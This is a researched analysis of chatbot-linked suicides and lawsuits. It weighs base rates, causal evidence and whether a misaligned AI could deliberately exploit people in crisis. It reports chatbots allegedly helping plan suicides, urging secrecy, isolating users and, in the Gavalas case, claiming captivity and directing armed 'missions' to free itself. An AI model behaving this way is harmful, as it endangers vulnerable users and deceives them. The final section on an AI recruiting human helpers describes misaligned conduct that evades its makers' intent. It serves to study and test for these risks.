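Of the mechanisms discussed here, only sycophancy and attachment have support from experiments with real users, and none of those experiments measured suicidal behaviour or violence. The evidence on long conversations comes only from tests of software, but it requires fewer assumptions about the user's mind. If ChatGPT should have told Adam to speak to his mother and did not, his family need not prove that what it wrote instead was persuasive, but they would still need some reason to think he would have gone to her.

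## Would these people have acted anyway, and do chatbots change the number of suicides?

Both sides say Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and OpenAI cites them to argue that the chatbot did not cause his death. A history like his raises the risk of suicide but doesn't make it inevitable. Most people who survive an attempt never die by suicide, and many say they decided to attempt suicide only minutes beforehand.

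### What happens to people who survive an attempt

*Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) reviewed 177 papers on people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. In the year after an attempt, 1.6% died by suicide. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues, 2026) followed 77,647 people in Sweden who first received hospital treatment for self-harm between the ages of 10 and 24. Within a year, 0.26% had died by suicide and 8.3% had made an attempt. Some of these young people may never have meant to die, whereas Adam allegedly made four attempts in two weeks, so his risk was probably much higher.

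These figures leave out people who died at their first attempt. *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* (2016) includes them, covering 1,490 residents of a Minnesota county whose first attempt came to medical attention. Of these, 48 died at that attempt, and 33 of the 1,442 survivors (2.3%) died by suicide later, 27 of them within a year. A study of survivors alone would have missed more than half of the deaths. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* found that people who had attempted suicide continued to die by suicide throughout its 37-year follow-up. Even so, nearly 95% of the Minnesota group had not died by suicide when the follow-up ended, between 3 and 25 years after the first attempt.

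The closest comparison to a chatbot that talks someone out of suicide may be a person who physically stops an attempt. An American study traced 515 people whom others had restrained between 1937 and 1971, and the great majority did not later die by suicide. But people who are stopped may be less determined than those who die. A rescue also tends to bring in relatives and doctors, which a chatbot's kind reply does not.

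### How long does the decision take?

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74.4% said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt.

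Studies elsewhere also found short intervals. Means Matter's *When?*, a page on a Harvard website, reports a study of people who had nearly died in suicide attempts, in which 24% said they attempted within five minutes of deciding and another 47% within an hour. In India, *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) found that the suicide process lasted a median of 30 minutes. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) studied 2,274 people in Japan. About 60% had first thought of suicide on the day of the attempt, though 424 had been thinking about it for more than a week.

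All of these figures come from survivors' memories. The Austrian patients who had deliberated longer also scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, so people who die may have deliberated longer than those who survive. *The forever decision* (2024) describes a much longer process, based on interviews with 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year. Their suicidal thoughts had begun at a median age of 15, and most had started planning long before the attempt.

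Both pictures can be true, because someone can live with a plan for years and then decide within minutes to act on it. Several current theories describe suicide this way, as a crisis that develops quickly in someone with lasting vulnerability, according to *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*. In interviews for *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people called their decision sudden, and they made it without resolving their doubts.

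Even somebody who has been suicidal since childhood could therefore be pushed into acting at the last moment. If a person can go from undecided to acting in ten minutes, a chatbot's reply or a phone call during that time could matter. Of the 82 Austrian patients, 63 had some contact with another person between the first thought and the attempt, and 16 of them mentioned their wish to die. Those conversations did not prevent the attempts, but the sample could not include anyone whose attempt a conversation had prevented.

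### Why the log cannot show what would have happened

Statisticians describe this problem by giving each person two possible outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the conversation and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it, where 1 means the person dies within the next month and 0 means they live. The conversation made the difference if $Y(1)=1$ and $Y(0)=0$. For Adam, $Y(1)=1$, but nobody can observe $Y(0)$ because the conversation took place.

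Even a complete chat log can't show whether someone would have died without the chatbot. Suppose a man reads a cruel reply and dies by suicide a few minutes later. Without that reply, he might still have died that night, died the following week, or recovered, and the log is consistent with all three. He might not have known himself which would have happened. When Deisenhammer's team asked survivors of suicide attempts what could have stopped them, most gave vague answers, such as that things would have been different without an argument.

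Hindsight also makes a log look more conclusive than it is. Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* that investigations after a suicide often suffer from this bias, and that nobody can usefully predict which individuals will die. A reader who knows that Sewell Setzer died by suicide will see warnings in the log's mentions of home, but would pass over the same words if the boy had lived.

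The closest thing to a control is how the same person reacted on another day, as when Sewell promised his chatbot that he would keep going. This comparison is imperfect because a person may be much harder to dissuade on some days than on others.

### How many users would die anyway?

Even if no single death can settle the matter, chatbots might still change the total number of suicides. To detect a change, researchers first need the base rate, which here means how many users would die by suicide if the product had no effect. Suppose that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that 9 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year:

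$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 108{,}000$$

This is about 2,100 deaths a week, or 300 a day. Hundreds of people would therefore die every day soon after using ChatGPT, even if it caused none of the deaths. That someone used it in the week before their death is almost no evidence by itself that it contributed. What they and the chatbot wrote is much better evidence.

The assumed rate is plausible but rough. World Health Organization figures for 2019, which Beezhold and colleagues cite, range from 0.31 to 87.48 per 100,000 between countries, with most of the world below 15. The rate in the United Kingdom was 11.4 in 2023. The total depends heavily on which of these rates best fits ChatGPT's users:

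| Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a week | A 1% change, in deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 9 | 108,000 | 2,100 | 1,080 |
| 11.4 | 136,800 | 2,600 | 1,370 |
| 15 | 180,000 | 3,500 | 1,800 |

A proper correction would divide users by age, sex and country, multiply each group by its own rate and add up the results. Young people often have lower rates than older adults. Nguyen and colleagues give worldwide ranges of 3.0 to 15.5 for young males and 0.9 to 10.3 for young females. If, for illustration, 30% of users were young with a rate of 6 and the rest had the British rate, the average would be 9.8 and the expected total about 117,000. National rates also include small children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so excluding them would raise the figure. Even after these corrections, users may be lonelier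 or healthier than other people of the same age and country.

At the assumed rate, a 1% rise or fall in suicides would mean 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year. Neither change would be visible in a list of cases. The largest published count of suits in the California proceeding is 33, and some of those plaintiffs survived. Even if all 33 were deaths that ChatGPT had caused within a single year, they would be 0.03% of the expected total.

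A 1% change would not be noticeable in national statistics either, because it is just 0.09 deaths per 100,000 people. The British rate rose by 0.5 between 1996 and 2023, despite decades of prevention work. Any difference in suicide rates before and after ChatGPT's launch would also include the effects of changes in the economy, in drinking and in how coroners classify deaths.

The total number of suicides is also a net figure. If ChatGPT caused 3,000 suicides a year and prevented 3,000 others, the total would stay the same. The families of the people who died would still have been wronged, and a company could not excuse those deaths by pointing to the ones it prevented.

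We also can't infer much about a particular death from a small average effect. If a chatbot multiplied every user's risk by a factor $R$ greater than 1, the share of users' suicides due to it would be $(R-1)/R$. For a 1% increase the share is about 1%, and it reaches half only if the chatbot doubles the risk. But a chatbot allegedly helped Adam with his plans, so it might have raised his risk far more than the average user's, just as a drug that is safe for most people can kill someone who is allergic to it.

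### What does OpenAI's 0.15% measure?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) converted the first figure into more than a million people a week, since ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million.

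To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing sensitive conversations, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations among real users. It called the estimate initial and said it could "change materially" as its methods improved. OpenAI described no outside check of the figure in its announcement.

The main difficulty is that the system must detect something rare. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 0.10% of users really show signs of planning, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI has not published these error rates, so the true share could be well below 0.15%, or above it if the system misses many cases.

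The estimate also provides no evidence about cause, and it leaves out users who never mention their suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many people are probably counted in more than one week.

Very few of these users will die soon. Even if every user who was going to die by suicide in a given week had told ChatGPT, they would make up fewer than one in 800 of the 1.8 million. Doctors face a milder version of this problem. Beezhold and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than one in 200 patients who came to hospital after a suicide attempt or in crisis died by suicide within six months. If the police were called automatically about every flagged user, nearly every call would therefore be about someone who was not about to die. Offering these users a conversation with a trained person is much less drastic, and many who were never going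 to die could still benefit.

The 0.15% figure does show how much good or harm ChatGPT's replies might do. About three-quarters of people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom are not under the care of mental health services at the time. If some of them confide in a chatbot, its answer may be the only response they get.

### Which cases become public?

A death reaches the news as a chatbot case only if the person used a chatbot, the log survived, and a relative was able to open it, found something alarming in it, and was willing to talk to a lawyer or a journalist. If Pierre or Adam had deleted his log, his death would probably have looked like any other suicide.

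This process misses some harmful conversations, perhaps many, and almost all helpful ones. People who lived alone, or whose families do not know they used a chatbot, are unlikely to appear in a lawsuit. Someone who puts off a suicide attempt after a good reply has no injury to sue over, and may never tell anyone they were close to making one.

The public cases are good evidence that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies, and companies can use the logs to find what to fix. But we can't tell from them whether chatbots increase or reduce the total number of suicides. The same 33 lawsuits could occur whether ChatGPT added 1,080 suicides a year or prevented 1,080, because some conversations would go terribly wrong either way.

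### Evidence that chatbots prevent suicides

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Replika, the app that Chail used. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used it for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that at least once it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

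The paper is inconsistent about what these students reported. Its abstract says that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", but the results section says that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide.

Among the 976 other students, 23% said Replika had encouraged contact with other people, while 8% said it had replaced some. In the group of thirty, the figures were 37% and 13%. This is some evidence that companions don't always isolate their users, although half or more of each group mentioned neither effect.

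Several features of the survey could exaggerate the benefit. It had no comparison group. It excluded anyone who stopped using the app within a month, and it could not include anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues recruited by email from a list of users and paid $20 for up to an hour's work, so people who liked Replika may have been more willing to answer. They also warn of selection bias.

The 3% can't be extended to all Replika users. The app had almost 25 million, and 3% of them would be about 750,000 people. At a rate of 9 per 100,000, only about 2,250 of 25 million people would die by suicide each year. Most attempts are not fatal, so an app could in principle stop many attempts for every death it prevented. Even so, the difference between 750,000 and 2,250 is so large that the thirty students must either be unusual or include people who would not have made an attempt that night.

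The thirty students' accounts of being helped are still worth taking seriously. Like the claim by Pierre's widow that he would be alive without Eliza, they depend on someone's judgement of what would otherwise have happened, but the students at least knew their own state of mind. It would be inconsistent to dismiss their accounts while accepting a relative's account of harm.

The survey took place in late 2021, around the time Chail was talking to Sarai. According to the paper, Replika then referred users to crisis lines as soon as they typed keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse, and clinical psychologists had written some of its replies. These referrals and scripted replies may therefore have helped the thirty students more than an affectionate persona did. The paper mentions no keywords about harming others, which might help explain why Sarai did so little to discourage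 Chail's talk of assassination.

The evidence for products built for therapy is somewhat better, but it does not show whether they affect suicide. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which depression symptoms fell moderately over two weeks (an effect size of 0.44). It also cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. Reducing depression could prevent some suicides, but the Woebot trial was far too short and too small to show that it did. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also used random assignment, but did not measure suicidal thoughts or attempts.

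### A study that could answer the question

The obvious study would randomly give some people a chatbot, keep it from others and count the suicides. It would need an impossible number of people. For an outcome with yearly risk $p$ and a difference $d$ between the groups, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The two constants give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With $p$ at 9 per 100,000 and a 1% change, $n$ is about 1.7 billion people per group, which is more than the study would get by dividing all of ChatGPT's users in two. Detecting even a 10% change would require about 17 million people per group.

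A trial among people at high risk could be much smaller. In the Swedish study, 8.3% of young people attempted suicide in the year after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. At that rate, researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to detect a one-fifth reduction in attempts. The trial could ethically compare a chatbot's normal response with a stronger one, such as an immediate offer to connect the user to a counsellor. There is some reason to expect human contact to help. In the Minnesota study, survivors with a follow-up psychiatric appointment had about a fifth of the odds of later suicide compared with those without one, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

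Such a trial would test whether the safeguard works, but not whether chatbots as a whole raise or lower the number of suicides. To study that, researchers could use changes that companies have already made, such as Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. With users' consent, an independent body could link accounts to hospital and death records, then compare people who lost access with similar people who did not, before and after each change. Sweden's registers show that records can be linked on a national scale, but Swedish researchers use identity numbers, which chatbot accounts usually don't include. The analysis would also have to separate the effect of using a companion from the distress of suddenly losing it.

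Researchers could make a fairer comparison than lawsuits allow by matching the conversations of each user who died, whether or not the family sued, with those of several living users of similar age, history and expressed risk. Clinicians would rate the chatbot's replies without knowing which users had died, so hindsight could not influence them. If replies that encouraged suicide or gave practical help with it were much more common among the users who died, that would be the strongest evidence yet that such replies matter. But people who are closer to acting may press harder for dangerous answers, so the researchers would also need to compare replies to equally desperate messages.

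## Do the cases show that an AI could exploit a person's crisis on purpose?

The explanations so far all treat the harm in these conversations as accidental. Companies trained models to please people, and the models kept doing so even when people needed something else. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could in principle do the same things on purpose. It could write messages but couldn't walk into a building or carry a parcel, so it might look for people to act for it. A lonely, frightened person who already trusts it more than anyone at home would be an obvious candidate.

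To turn a person in crisis into a helper, the system would have to notice the crisis, win the person's trust, isolate them, direct them to an act it had chosen, and keep control until they carried it out. A case supports the worry that an AI could do this on purpose only if it documents one of these steps and the step is hard to explain without a goal. A system with a goal would tend to persist, returning to the same act when the user changed the subject and leading different people to it in different ways, whereas a system that is only continuing a story mostly follows the user's lead.

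### Noticing, befriending and isolating

A chatbot can detect a crisis and gain a person's trust without pursuing a goal. ChatGPT told Adam Raine that he was describing suicidal ideation, and a chatbot that couldn't detect suicidal ideation would be less safe. Ordinary training and design produce sycophancy and attachment, which can lead people to trust a chatbot.

Isolation is harder to explain as simple agreement. When Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans for someone to find, ChatGPT asked him not to. This exchange is probably the best place to look for steering in these logs, because the chatbot opposed what he said he wanted, and the effect was to keep rescuers away. But after months as Adam's confidant, the model could have written this just by continuing in that role. The complaint also doesn't show ChatGPT using his isolation for anything.

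A newer lawsuit makes a similar allegation about Google's chatbot, Gemini. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) summarises a complaint that the firm helped file on 4 November for a 13-year-old girl. She began using Gemini heavily on a school laptop in December 2025, and by March was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The chatbot allegedly diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

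Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that the girl did not attempt suicide and that she told her mother she had thought about wanting to be dead. If Gemini did coach her to keep quiet, the coaching didn't fully work. Google replied that it has shown hotline information in search for years and has built the same protections into its AI search features. Neither account suggests that Gemini benefited from her secrecy.

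### Where a chatbot enters the path to a harmful act

An AI system looking for human helpers would have less to do if it found someone already close to acting. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), by Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, describes how employees come to betray or attack their own organisations. In their model, a person starts with predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition or a history of breaking rules, and then comes under stress at work, at home or over money. The person then behaves in ways that should worry others, who respond badly by ignoring the behaviour or making matters worse. The risk of a harmful act grows as these factors accumulate.

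Jaswant Singh Chail had the predispositions and stressors before he joined Replika. There were also signs of trouble, though most were easy to miss. He had a metal mask made at a forge and the crossbow sent to a workplace, and his family noticed his lack of energy. He told almost nobody what he was planning. Apart from imagined figures, Hilliard's summary of the journal mentions only two listeners, Sarai and a horse in a field.

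In this model, the chatbot mainly entered at the last stage, as a confidant that received the warning and responded badly. By then, a manipulator in its place would have had little left to do. In the email he tried to send his sister on Christmas morning, Chail wrote that he didn't think a lot could have stopped him. But he gave himself up a few hours later and credited something the chatbot had written, so he may have been a poor judge of what could stop him.

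The model has limits when applied to chatbot users. An employer chooses its staff, watches them work and can send a manager to talk to them, whereas a chatbot company sees only what the user types or uploads. Shaw and Sellers were explaining betrayal and attacks by insiders, and the path to suicide may be different. Researchers also built the model by looking back at people who had done harm, so it can't show how many people with the same history never harm anyone. And it wasn't designed to account for a chatbot, which replies at any hour and can itself push the person further along the path.

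### Jonathan Gavalas and the missions near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Almost everything publicly known about the conversations comes from the complaint, whose claims no court has tested.

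Jonathan was in difficulty before he began talking to the chatbot. In January 2025 his wife told him she wanted a divorce, and he faced a domestic violence charge over an altercation that allegedly took place that night. A few months later the couple stopped paying their mortgage, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, which cites county records. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says that Jonathan had no history of mental illness, was very close to his family and went to work every day with his father.

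In August he asked Gemini about video games, shopping and travel. On the 12th he started using its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. Two days later he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, on a $250-a-month plan. According to the complaint, the chatbot then adopted a persona he hadn't asked for. It called itself Xia, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, and by September it was calling him its husband.

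Xia allegedly claimed to be a conscious superintelligence in "digital captivity" and said that Jonathan had been chosen to free it. It told him that federal agents were watching him, advised him to buy weapons "off the books" and said that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent it a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, it claimed to look up the number and answered, "They have followed you home." The accusation against his father could have isolated Jonathan the most, because his father, Joel, saw him every working day and was well placed to notice a change.

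The missions began on 29 September, when Gemini allegedly sent Jonathan on a 90-minute drive to a storage site near Miami International Airport. He was to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become the AI's body, and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck, the records and any witnesses. He went there armed and, according to Fortune (2026), in tactical gear. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports that, according to the complaint, the only reason the attack didn't happen was that no truck appeared. On 1 October the chatbot sent him back for a different body, a medical mannequin supposedly kept in one of the storage rooms. He tried to get in, but this mission also failed.

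Gemini then allegedly told him that he could leave his own body and join it. It talked him through his worry about what his death would do to his family, and started a countdown. He wrote that he was terrified and scared to die. According to the complaint, the chatbot offered no help and encouraged him to go on. This is closer than anything in the other cases to what Michelle Carter did. She was convicted for telling a frightened person to continue after he had stopped. But the published excerpts don't show that Jonathan had stopped, or how long after the last reply he died.

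His account triggered 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks, according to the complaint, but Google never restricted it. The company did little in response beyond the hotline referrals that it says Gemini gave.

Google says the conversations were fantasy role-play. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the company said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had "referred the individual to a crisis hotline many times". It said its models generally perform well in such conversations but are not perfect.

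Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises what appears to be the latest public filing, from July. In that filing, Google argues that nobody can bring a tort claim (a civil claim for causing harm) over a "hazard" in the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or over editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse. It also argues that the First Amendment protects people's use of expressive tools like Gemini. The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the motion.

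### Was it a shared fiction?

According to The Indian Express, Jonathan Gavalas asked Gemini whether this was a "role playing experience" so lifelike that a player might start to wonder whether it was a game. Gemini allegedly said no and treated his doubt as a symptom of dissociation. Gavalas was trying to step out of the fiction, and if Gemini denied that it was fiction, the two were no longer sharing it.

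Gemini may also have told him that it was an AI, as Google says. That would not have done much to weaken his belief in the story, because the character he loved in it was a sentient AI in captivity. To contradict the story, Gemini would have had to say that it wasn't conscious, that nobody was following him and that there was no robot. Google doesn't claim in its public statement that Gemini said any of this.

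It is less clear who invented the missions. The law firm Edelson, which represents Jonathan's family, writes on its website that Gemini "planned real-world missions with him" and also that it sent him to the airport area. If Gemini and Jonathan planned the missions together, Jonathan might have come up with the robot, the airport or the federal agents, and the chatbot with the rest. According to the Miami Herald, the lawsuit doesn't provide full transcripts. Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* reproduces the complaint's summary, in which the plaintiff claims that Gemini "pushed" him to stage an attack, but that is the plaintiff's description and not a quotation from the chat log.

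If every mission did come from Gemini, then it directed him, which matters a great deal to his family's case. But it could have done so without any aim of its own. The person running a role-playing game sends players on quests only to make a good game. A model continuing a spy thriller would likewise produce another assignment, because that is what comes next in spy thrillers. The chatbot used real companies and locations, so he could drive to the places in the story.

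The death of Thongbue Wongbandue suggests that a chatbot needs little purpose to persuade someone to go somewhere. He was 76 and had begun having episodes of confusion when Meta's chatbot persona Big sis Billie repeatedly told him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and died in March 2025. His visit would have been of no apparent use to the software.

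The missions look more like something a misaligned AI might pursue, since their stated purpose was to free one, but they could not have worked. The model behind Gemini runs in Google's data centres, and neither a robot in a truck nor a mannequin in a storage room would have given it somewhere else to run. The final instruction, if Gemini gave it, led to the death of the only helper it had. A few excerpts can't rule out that the system had a real aim and a badly mistaken idea of how to achieve it. But Gemini also claimed to have broken into a government file server, which was almost certainly another invention, and this makes it more likely that the model was producing whatever fit the story.

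Joel Gavalas's case against Google doesn't depend on Gemini having aims of its own. In his complaint, he says that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction" and blames Google for designing it never to break character and to treat distress as a "storytelling opportunity". This isn't evidence against the exploitation hypothesis, because his lawyers can sue a company but not a piece of software, and have no reason to argue that the software schemed. Still, even his account, the most damaging one available, explains what happened without a scheming system. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes his description of Jonathan as an "armed operative in an imagined war", which makes it hard to say what side Gemini could have been on.

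### How persuasive is an AI with a goal?

None of the cases shows how well a chatbot can persuade people when someone instructs it to pursue a particular aim. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

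The donation result is more relevant to the exploitation hypothesis than the debating result, because giving money is an act, and people often change their opinions without changing what they do. But we can't tell from the ratio alone how many people gave. If canvassers persuaded 4% of people and an AI persuaded nearly 12%, most people would still have refused both. The result is also evidence only of ability, because researchers choose the goal in an experiment like this. It can't show that a system would form such a goal by itself.

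The participants were also not in crisis, and a crisis could make people easier or harder to persuade. Someone who has barely slept, trusts the chatbot and has nobody else to ask may be much easier to persuade than a volunteer in a study. Many survivors of suicide attempts report only minutes between the decision and the attempt, which leaves little time to consult anyone else. But people in crisis can also be very hard to persuade. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he still died by suicide. It may be easier to push people further towards something they are already considering than to dissuade them, but an experiment on donations can't test that.

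The acts also differ. A donation is quick, legal and respectable, and the donor gives up some money. Persuading someone to attack strangers means overcoming their fear, conscience and any second thoughts during a 90-minute drive. Applying the figure of nearly three times to violence or suicide would be a mistake.

### The case for worrying, and the case against

One reason to worry is that these systems influenced people without, as far as anyone knows, aiming to. A chatbot that was only continuing a story apparently got an armed man to drive to an airport twice in three days. A system with a goal could avoid the mistakes that ended those missions, such as relying on a truck that didn't exist. Hackenburg's results suggest that current systems are very persuasive when persuasion is their task.

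A system with many users also wouldn't have to persuade a typical one. About 1.8 million people may show ChatGPT signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a hypothetical one in 10,000 of them would carry out an errand for it, that would be 180 people, so a low success rate is not very reassuring.

An AI would face practical obstacles, though. A model normally sees one user's conversation at a time, so it would need much wider access to search millions of people for the most willing. It would also leave a written record of its instructions on the company's servers. That record protects people only if somebody reads it, and the 38 flags on Jonathan's account suggest that nobody did, or that nobody with the power to act was worried enough.

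The case against reading these deaths as early examples of exploitation is that the behaviour mostly fits a storyteller better than a recruiter:

| What happened, or allegedly happened | If the system were using the person | If it were continuing a story |
|---|---|---|
| Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live | Unlikely, since it helped to end the attack | Likely from a devoted girlfriend |
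| Dany told Sewell not to hurt himself | Possible, if it wanted to keep him available | Likely from a lover |
| ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave a sign | Likely | Possible from a sole confidant |
| Gemini told Jonathan that this was not role-play | Likely | Likely, if the character never steps out of the story |
| Gemini sent Jonathan to meet a robot that didn't exist | Unlikely, unless the system was badly confused | Likely in a thriller |
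| Gemini encouraged Jonathan to die | Unlikely, since it would lose its helper | Likely, once the story had turned to reunion after death |

The acts have nothing in common that would benefit an AI. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre and saw himself as a Sith Lord, Pierre wanted to save the climate, and Sewell wanted to be with a queen from a television series. In each case, the act or the promise grew out of what the user already cared about. The products came from five companies and ran on different models. The version of GPT-J behind Eliza was small even by the standards of 2023 and very unlikely to have carried out a secret plan over six weeks. If unrelated systems go wrong in the same way, the cause is more likely something they share, such as role-play and training that rewards agreement.

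A clever system might make its steering look like this kind of accident. If so, these logs can't support the exploitation hypothesis, because the hypothesis would fit any logs. The worry about a future system has to depend on experiments that test models' abilities and aims, with the cases as evidence of how vulnerable some users are.

The Gavalas log could provide a better test than anything published so far. Google, or an outside evaluator with access to the log and the old model, could stop the conversation just before the first mission and have the model write the next reply several hundred times. If the replies varied widely (a poem, a letter to a newspaper, a treasure hunt, a trip to the airport), that would suggest the model was telling a story. If they kept returning to acts that would get the software more access or computing power, that would be worrying, although the model might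 only be following a stock plot about captive AIs. The evaluators would therefore need to repeat the test with the same frightened user in a story about something else, such as a ghost or a lost treasure, and check whether the model still proposed acts that would benefit it.
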